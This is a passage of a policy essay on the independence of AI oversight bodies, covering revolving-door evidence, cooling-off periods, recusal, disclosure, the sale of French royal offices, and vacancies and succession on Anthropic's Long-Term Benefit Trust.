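Overseers with ties to several AI developers may not be safe choices, despite the second row of the table. A drug company's competitors often gain when the FDA rejects its drug, so ties to both sides can cancel out. AI developers compete too, and an overseer with ties to several of them may well have no reason to favour one over another. But all of them might dislike a rule that delayed every new model by three months, and an overseer who hoped to work for any of them would have a reason to oppose it.

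### Regulators who later join the industry

Evidence on later jobs is more mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied American patent examiners. Examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. These patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

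The leniency towards firms that never hired the examiner is the most worrying result, because no deal can explain it. The examiners seem to have been protecting their chances of a future job, and a rule against corrupt bargains wouldn't have caught them.

By contrast, at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, lawyers who later joined law firms that defend clients against the agency had, if anything, been tougher than their colleagues. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over false accounting. It found some evidence of leniency in the Washington office, but not elsewhere.

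One explanation is that different employers want different things. A law firm wants someone who can fight a hard case, and a lawyer shows this by winning hard cases for the SEC. An AI developer hiring a head of testing may likewise want an overseer with a record of finding flaws, but for a job promoting its products or speaking for it in public, it may prefer one who has never embarrassed it. The hope of a job could therefore make some overseers stricter and others more lenient, depending on the job they want.

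Neither study covers part-time oversight board members, who usually have careers elsewhere and may not need a new employer. They can still be rewarded later. *Hidden conflicts?* (Piller, 2018), an article in Science, examined 107 doctors who had voted on FDA panels. Of these, 40 later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs their panels had backed, or from competitors. A declaration of interests at the time of the vote could not have included this later money.

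### How long to make people wait

A cooling-off period makes it harder for a developer to reward an overseer with a job. A member who has left can no longer vote, so the developer has less reason to keep an informal promise a year later. It may keep the promise anyway to impress the members who are still serving, but the delay makes the reward less certain, which weakens its influence on a member's votes.

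American accounting law has an unusual version of this rule. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or takes one of its top finance jobs within a year, they may keep the job, but the company has to find a new audit firm. An AI law could similarly refuse recognition to a safety committee's approvals for a year if the developer hires one of the committee's members, which would give the developer its own reason to wait before hiring them.

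The European Union instead requires former members of the European Commission to report new jobs for two years after they leave, and the Commission can refuse those that conflict with their old duties. Former members can also receive part of their old salary for up to two years. Paying departing members would be cheap for a small committee. If five members earned $100,000 each and one left every year, a full year's pay after leaving would add $100,000 to an annual salary bill of $500,000.

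The cost to members could be far greater. A professor with a permanent university post loses nothing by promising not to work for a developer, but an engineer who could earn $1 million a year there would give up far more than a year's committee pay. A long ban would therefore tend to fill committees with academics and retired people. That might make the committees more independent, but they also need people who have recently trained or tested large models.

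A one-year wait seems a reasonable compromise for AI. Confidential knowledge about models goes out of date quickly, and few good candidates would refuse a seat over a wait that short. Under this rule, Cuéllar could have joined Anthropic in August 2027. Someone independent of the company should be able to shorten the wait, for example for a member who had served only a few weeks, and publish the reasons.

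The rule should also cover the developer's main competitors. Otherwise a member could move straight to a rival with fresh knowledge of unreleased models. Hoping for that job might also make the member too harsh on the company they oversee.

### Job talks and recusal

A waiting period covers only the time after someone leaves. American federal employees who are still serving may not work on matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Many senior officials must also tell their ethics office within three business days of starting such talks. A company could easily adopt both rules for its trustees or safety committee, and they would have settled the question about Cuéllar's timing.

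A complete ban on job talks during the term would be simpler, but members would have to leave without a next job lined up, which is easier for those with savings. The ban would also be hard to enforce against informal hints, such as a remark over dinner that the company always needs good people. Requiring members to report any job approach and step aside from decisions about the company is less strict but more realistic.

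Recusal works best when a conflict affects only a few decisions. Vince can easily leave the room when OpenAI discusses its contract with BNY, but if he stepped aside from every decision that affected what OpenAI's customers could buy, he would miss most of the board's important work. Christiano's recusal is workable because CAISI has other people who can evaluate models. A similar recusal wouldn't work for an SSC member, who would have almost nothing left to do after staying out of decisions on OpenAI's models.

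On a small committee, recusal can also decide the outcome. If three of five members must agree to delay a model and two recuse themselves, the other three must all vote for the delay, so each recusal has the same effect as a vote for release. Independently chosen substitutes would avoid this. The committee could also lower the number of votes required when members step aside, though two people might then be enough to delay a model.

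### Disclosure and pay

Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt and the one most easily overrated. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Guessing the value of coins is very different from overseeing AI safety, but the result is a good reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict of interest resolves it.

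Disclosure is more useful when someone else can act on it. If OpenAI published how much Nubank and BNY pay it, the attorneys general could judge for themselves whether the two directors are independent. The company could give a range without disclosing its prices. Members should also keep filing declarations for a year or two after they leave, so that outsiders can see later payments like those Piller found.

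Numerical limits on business ties leave less to a board's discretion, but they have to suit the size of the company. Under Nasdaq's rules for listed companies, a director isn't independent if they run a firm whose payments to the company exceed 5% of the company's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. For a developer with revenue of $40 billion, that limit is $2 billion a year, and a bank run by a director could be one of its largest customers while paying far less. The limit also doesn't measure how much the bank depends on the developer, which may affect the director's judgement more than the developer's need for the bank. A safety body could set a much lower limit and let someone outside the company grant exceptions.

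Pay should come from a source that the developer can't easily cut off, like the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. A government could instead charge every developer a fee and pay overseers from the common fund. Either method can fund a salary high enough to attract people who would otherwise work in industry. But if members need reappointment to stay on, a higher salary also gives them more to lose, so generous pay works best with a single term.

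### Signs that holders treat seats as assets

A pattern of hiring might show that overseers use their seats for private gain, but one overseer taking a job with the developer doesn't. If a developer repeatedly hired its most lenient overseers and passed over equally qualified strict ones, the strict ones would have good reason to think their votes had kept them from being hired. If it hired both at similar rates, it would more likely be hiring them for their expertise. As with length of service, researchers would need data from several bodies to tell.

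Researchers could learn more from less data by looking at timing. They could compare a member's requests for extra tests in the last year of service with those of colleagues who reviewed the same models. If members who went on to work for the developer became more lenient in their final months and the others didn't, the hope of a job would be the likely cause. Knowing when job talks began would make this test much more precise, because the change should come at about that point.

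Contracts could provide evidence of whether directors' seats benefit the other companies they run. If Nubank or BNY received larger discounts or earlier access to models after July 2026 than similar banks with no one on OpenAI's boards, that would suggest a commercial benefit. Equal treatment would be evidence against one, although a director might still vote cautiously in the hope of better terms later. An auditor could compare the contracts without publishing any bank's prices, but the auditor shouldn't report to the audit committee that Vince chairs.

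## Resignation, vacancies and the choice of a successor

The most direct way to profit from a seat is to sell it. For more than two centuries, the holders of many French royal offices could legally sell their offices or leave them to their children.

### How French offices became hereditary

From the sixteenth century, the French crown raised money by selling positions in its law courts and tax administration. A buyer normally kept the office for life. He could also resign in favour of a named successor, usually a relative or someone who had paid him, and the crown would appoint that person for a fee.

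These transfers were void if the old holder died within forty days of resigning. The office then went back to the crown, which could sell it again. An ageing judge could resign early and lose his position, or carry on and risk leaving his family nothing.

In 1604 the crown offered office holders a yearly exemption from the forty-day rule for a fee of one-sixtieth of the office's official value. If a holder died during a year he had paid for, his heirs could keep the office or sell it. The fee became known as the Paulette, after Charles Paulet, the financier who first collected it. For an office valued at 60,000 livres, the fee was 1,000 livres. If the holder had a 3% chance of dying suddenly that year, his family's expected loss without the exemption was 1,800 livres, so the fee was worth paying.

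Holders already had life tenure and could choose their successors. The exemption from the forty-day rule made the office inheritable, because a family no longer depended on the holder resigning in time. The philosopher Montesquieu inherited a senior judgeship in Bordeaux from his uncle in 1716 and sold it ten years later.

Montesquieu also defended the system because he thought that in a monarchy, chance would produce better officials than the king's choice. His view has some merit, since a king couldn't easily dismiss judges who owned their offices, and the courts often resisted him. But the crown granted the Paulette for only a few years at a time, which gave it some leverage. In 1648 it offered to renew the arrangement for most of the high courts if their judges gave up four years' pay. The judges joined forces against the crown, and the dispute helped start the Fronde, a civil war.

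### One vote among five

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect new members together, so a trustee can't leave a seat to a relative or friend without persuading the others. Trustees also can't sell their power over the board. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of an Associated Press story, the five trustees vote the Trust's single share as a unit and can't sell it.

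The company's leaders have some influence over the choice, partly because the trustees must consult the company before they vote. When Richard Fontaine, who heads a security think tank, became a trustee, he said in Anthropic's announcement that his conversations with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the Trust's team had convinced him that the company took the risks seriously. A sensible candidate would want such conversations, but they also let the chief executive and the president form an opinion of someone who will help choose their supervisors.

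A self-perpetuating body, whose members choose their own successors, can keep the same outlook for decades even though no member has a permanent seat. Suppose three trustees favour quick releases and two want longer testing. With one-year terms, the three can replace both dissenters within a year. With five-year terms ending one at a time, they may need five years to reach the same 5–0 majority. Whoever names the successors therefore determines the body's eventual outlook, and the length of the term affects how fast it changes.

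This example assumes that departing members can vote on their own successors. If they can't, and one of the three leaves first, the remaining four split 2–2 and the seat may stay empty. An outside appointer who wanted longer testing could instead fill that seat and immediately give the two dissenters a majority.

Outsiders can also abolish the trustees' seats by dissolving the Trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that this requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model for more tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. The newsletter thezvi reads the prospectus similarly.

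All seven founders must agree to dissolve the Trust, so any one who still believed in it could save it. How long this protection lasts depends on what happens to a founder's veto when that founder leaves or dies. If the veto lapses, each departure makes the Trust easier to dissolve. If the rule always requires seven approvals, the first death could make the Trust almost permanent.

### Nine trustees in three years

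Nine people have served on the Trust since Anthropic introduced it in September 2023. Most of the details below come from Anthropic's own notices.

| Trustee | Main post when appointed | Joined | Left | Months served | Post after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Sept 2023 | Still serving | 38 | |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 | 3 | Same post |
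| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Sept 2023 | Apr 2024 | 7 | Head of AI safety at a US government institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | Sept 2023 | Jan 2026 | 28 | Same post |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | Sept 2023 | Jan 2026 | 28 | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | 18 | |
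| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment | Jan 2026 | Aug 2026 | 6 | Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution | July 2026 | Still serving | 4 or 5 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics professor at Harvard | Oct 2026 | Still serving | 1 | |

(Months run from the public announcement to the departure or to 4 December 2026.)

Three of the five seats were filled in September 2026. Stubbs filled a fourth on 21 October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The remaining seat has been vacant since August, when Cuéllar left to work for Anthropic.

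The one-year terms have not forced anyone out quickly. Bahl and Robinson stayed for 28 months, so their colleagues must have renewed them at least twice or let them stay on after their terms ended. Shah is the only original trustee left and the only person who was on the Trust for all four later appointments. He has had more chances than anyone else to influence its membership, though he may have had only one vote each time.

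All five of the Trust's seats were filled for only about three months, and it had three trustees for roughly 22 of its first 38 months. If each new trustee is matched to the seat that had been empty longest, the vacancies lasted about 18, 21, 6 and 9 months. The average is 13.5 months, which is longer than a trustee's one-year term.

The trustees have become faster at filling seats, and appointments can reasonably take time because candidates need the right expertise and no financial stake in Anthropic, and many qualified people already work for a developer or own shares in one. Still, the delays undermine the case for one-year terms. Morley and colleagues argued that short terms let trustees re-evaluate each other often, but the trustees can't easily drop a weak colleague if it takes a year to find a replacement.

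### What empty seats do to a vote

The number of trustees needed to elect a director depends on the Trust's voting rules. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a writer using the name loops, noted on 7 October that the Trust Agreement was not public. Two weeks later, and four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the Trust's governing provisions as undisclosed. The cover of the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), confirms that the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors.

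Three common voting rules give different answers. The table shows the smallest number of trustees who could elect a director under each.

| Trustees serving | Majority of all five seats | Majority of serving trustees | Majority at a meeting, if more than half of serving trustees attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Impossible | 2 | 2 |

From August until Stubbs arrived, the Trust had three trustees. If a majority of serving trustees was enough, two of them could have chosen most of Anthropic's board, and anyone who wanted to influence the choice had to persuade only those two. If the Trust needed a majority of all five trustee seats, all three had to agree, and any one of them could block a candidate.

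The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted, allows the remaining trustees to act despite a vacancy and to decide by majority. Delaware, where Anthropic set up the Trust, has its own statute, but the rules in a trust agreement usually take priority over the statute.

A vacancy on the company's board had a more visible effect. Jay Kreps, the first director the Trust elected, resigned in May 2026. According to loops, the reason was presumably a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

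For more than four months, the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but did not use it. If the board had split evenly between the two groups on delaying a model, Dario Amodei would have decided. Leaving one seat unfilled was enough to create this situation, without anyone overriding the Trust or changing its powers.

OpenAI's board had unfilled seats in 2023 because three of its nine directors had left. The four votes that dismissed Sam Altman were a majority of the remaining six directors but would not have been a majority of a full board. Vacancies can help either side in a dispute, depending on who leaves.

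The listing may have given Anthropic's founders a say in who holds the Trust's deciding seat. Head Topics reports that the Trust elects three directors directly and nominates a fourth, who can't join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Head Topics expects the founders to control this committee. The word "generally" in the prospectus allows for such an exception, but the detailed provisions would have to confirm it.

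If this account is right, the Trust has less power than its four seats out of seven suggest. If the Trust nominates a strict director and the committee refuses, the seat stays empty and the board can split 3–3. If the chief executive still breaks ties, the founders gain from the refusal and have little reason to compromise. If nobody breaks ties, a proposal that splits the board fails. That would favour the founders when the Trust's directors wanted to stop something already under way, but it would favour the Trust when a release needed the board's approval.

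Enough unfilled vacancies can disable a body. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body for several years after its dispute over Seung Wha Chang. In December 2019 only one member remained, and an appeal required three, so the body could no longer take a case, even though its last members had fixed terms and nobody had dismissed them.

### Resigning in protest

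An overseer who is outvoted can resign and explain why. This may embarrass the company, but the overseer also gives up their vote and leaves a seat for someone else to fill.

Google's external advisory council on AI shows that resignation may achieve little by itself. In 2019 the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew within days of the council's launch, while Google employees were petitioning for the removal of another member, Kay Coles James of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Google, which controlled every seat, closed the council about a week after announcing it. The withdrawal and the petition came so close together that it is hard to tell how much difference Acquisti made, but the employees' petition probably had more effect.

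The departures from Ben & Jerry's board did more harm to the cause the directors wanted to defend. The last three independent directors either resigned or were forced out by the company. This left nobody to elect independent successors, and the company named three new directors itself.

Whether an overseer should resign depends a good deal on who fills the seat. If the developer does, a strict member who resigns gives it the chance to appoint someone more lenient. On a self-perpetuating body, the majority gains another vote, although the dissenter might negotiate over the successor before leaving. Resignation weakens oversight less if an independent official fills the seat and has a reason to listen to the departing member.

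Resignations matter more when a body needs a quorum to act. Suppose a five-member safety committee needs four members present to approve a model. If two members resign, the developer can't release the model until someone fills at least one seat. But if the committee must act to stop a release, the same two resignations leave it unable to stop it, and a developer would welcome them.

A credible threat to resign is often more useful than resigning, because the member still has a vote while the company considers its response. The threat works best when the member's reasons for leaving would embarrass the company and it can't keep them secret. A confidentiality agreement that stopped a departing member from describing a disagreement would make the threat much weaker.

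When a director of a company listed in the United States resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, the company must report the circumstances within four business days and file any letter the director writes about the disagreement. Anthropic's directors have been able to make a disagreement public this way since the company listed in November 2026. The trustees are not directors, so the rule doesn't appear to cover them.

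An AI safety body could adopt a similar rule for all its members. A departing member could send a statement to a regulator at once and publish a version without security details later. The company should be able to reply to the statement, since a member who resigns in anger may be wrong, but not to delay or edit it.

### Ways to fill an empty seat

A deadline for filling vacancies is the simplest remedy. OpenAI had one year to find a second nonprofit director from outside the company's board, and met that deadline with about six weeks to spare. This is some evidence that deadlines work, but also that a body may leave a seat empty for most of the time allowed. Ninety days would be a better target for a safety committee that reviews models every few months. Missing the deadline also needs to have an automatic consequence, or the members can ignore it.

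Holdover rules let a member whose term has ended stay until a successor takes over. This protects against an appointing authority that wants to weaken a body by leaving seats empty, but it can also turn a fixed term into an indefinite one. Ellen Weintraub's single six-year term on the US Federal Election Commission ended in 2007, but she stayed under such a rule until President Trump removed her in 2025. During those eighteen years she lacked the security of a fixed term, because presidents could have replaced her by getting a successor confirmed.

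A holdover rule, which lets members stay until their successors join, would have done little for most of the Trust's vacancies. Christiano and Cuéllar took jobs that made it hard or impossible to stay. But Bahl and Robinson left at the end of their terms. Cuéllar joined at the same time and filled only one of the three seats that were then empty. Under a holdover rule, Bahl and Robinson might have stayed until their successors joined, which would have kept all five seats filled until Cuéllar left in August. Limiting holdovers to three to six months would preserve much of this benefit without letting members stay for years.

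Alternatively, someone outside the body could make the appointment if the members miss a deadline. Commercial arbitration often works this way. Each side picks one arbitrator, the two try to agree on a third, and an institution chooses if they fail. Courts can similarly appoint trustees, though a judge with no knowledge of AI may recruit poorly for an oversight board. A charter could instead give the task to a panel of university presidents or retired judges.

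Knowing that an outsider might fill the vacancy should encourage members to agree. But a faction that expects to like the outsider's choice will have a reason to block every candidate until the deadline passes. If the outsider must choose from a shortlist, the choice can't depart far from what the members wanted, and members who disagree can still each put someone on the list. For the Trust, the outsider shouldn't be Anthropic's board or its founders, because they would then gain from a deadlock among the trustees.

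Public nominations widen the search beyond the people members already know, which is where they tend to look for successors. The UN's scientific panel drew more than 2,600 applicants for 40 seats through an open call. The Trust could accept nominations from anyone and still make the final choice itself. Some strong candidates wouldn't want the public to know they had applied and failed, so the Trust could keep names private and publish only the number of nominees, their fields and the criteria it used.

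A combination would suit the Trust best. It could call for nominations as soon as a trustee announces a departure, let a departing trustee who has no conflict of interest stay for up to three months, and have an outside panel choose the successor if the seat is still empty after six months. Under those rules, none of the Trust's four completed vacancies would have lasted much longer than six months, whereas the longest lasted 21. The trustees would keep control over the choice unless they failed to fill the seat in time.

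The same procedure should apply to directors the Trust elects. If an outside appointer could have filled Kreps's seat after six months, the board could not have stayed at 3–3 indefinitely. Six months may be too long for these seats, because one vacancy removes the Trust's majority.

### Does self-selection narrow a body?

The usual worry about a body that chooses its own members is that they will pick people like themselves, who will then do the same. After several rounds, nobody may be left who would raise an unpopular objection. But members may also notice what their group lacks and recruit someone who can provide it.

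The Trust's appointments so far seem to be widening its range of professional experience. Its first five members included an AI alignment researcher and the heads of two organisations working on global health. Later appointees included a national security specialist, a former judge, an economist and an astrophysicist. Kahn reports that Stubbs led Harvard's science division from 2018 to 2024 and belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. Bernanke will also advise on Anthropic's economic research.

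Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the Trust should have, but none of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety research, as Christiano had. Stubbs uses AI tools in his work and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce AI-assisted research, which is relevant but much narrower. The trustees could choose an AI safety researcher for the empty seat.

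A count of trustees' job titles doesn't show how much their opinions or backgrounds differ. A physicist, a banker and a lawyer may all trust the same chief executive, while two safety researchers may disagree sharply about whether to release a model. All four current trustees work mainly at American institutions, although the Trust's purpose is to benefit humanity.

The best evidence would come from the candidates the trustees considered but didn't choose. Before each vote, an outside researcher could record the shortlisted candidates' expertise, their past positions on AI risk and their ties to Anthropic and the sitting trustees. If the trustees repeatedly passed over equally qualified people who disagreed with them, self-selection would be narrowing the body's range of views. If they chose dissenters roughly in proportion to their share of the shortlist, any narrowing would have to come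 from how they built the shortlist.

Four appointments are too few for this test, so researchers would need to include other self-perpetuating boards. They should also compare these with boards appointed by outsiders, because any board that recruits from a small field may show a narrow range of opinion. They would then need to follow both groups through several complete changes of membership and measure whether differences of opinion shrink faster on the self-perpetuating boards. At the Trust's pace so far, one complete change takes more than three years.
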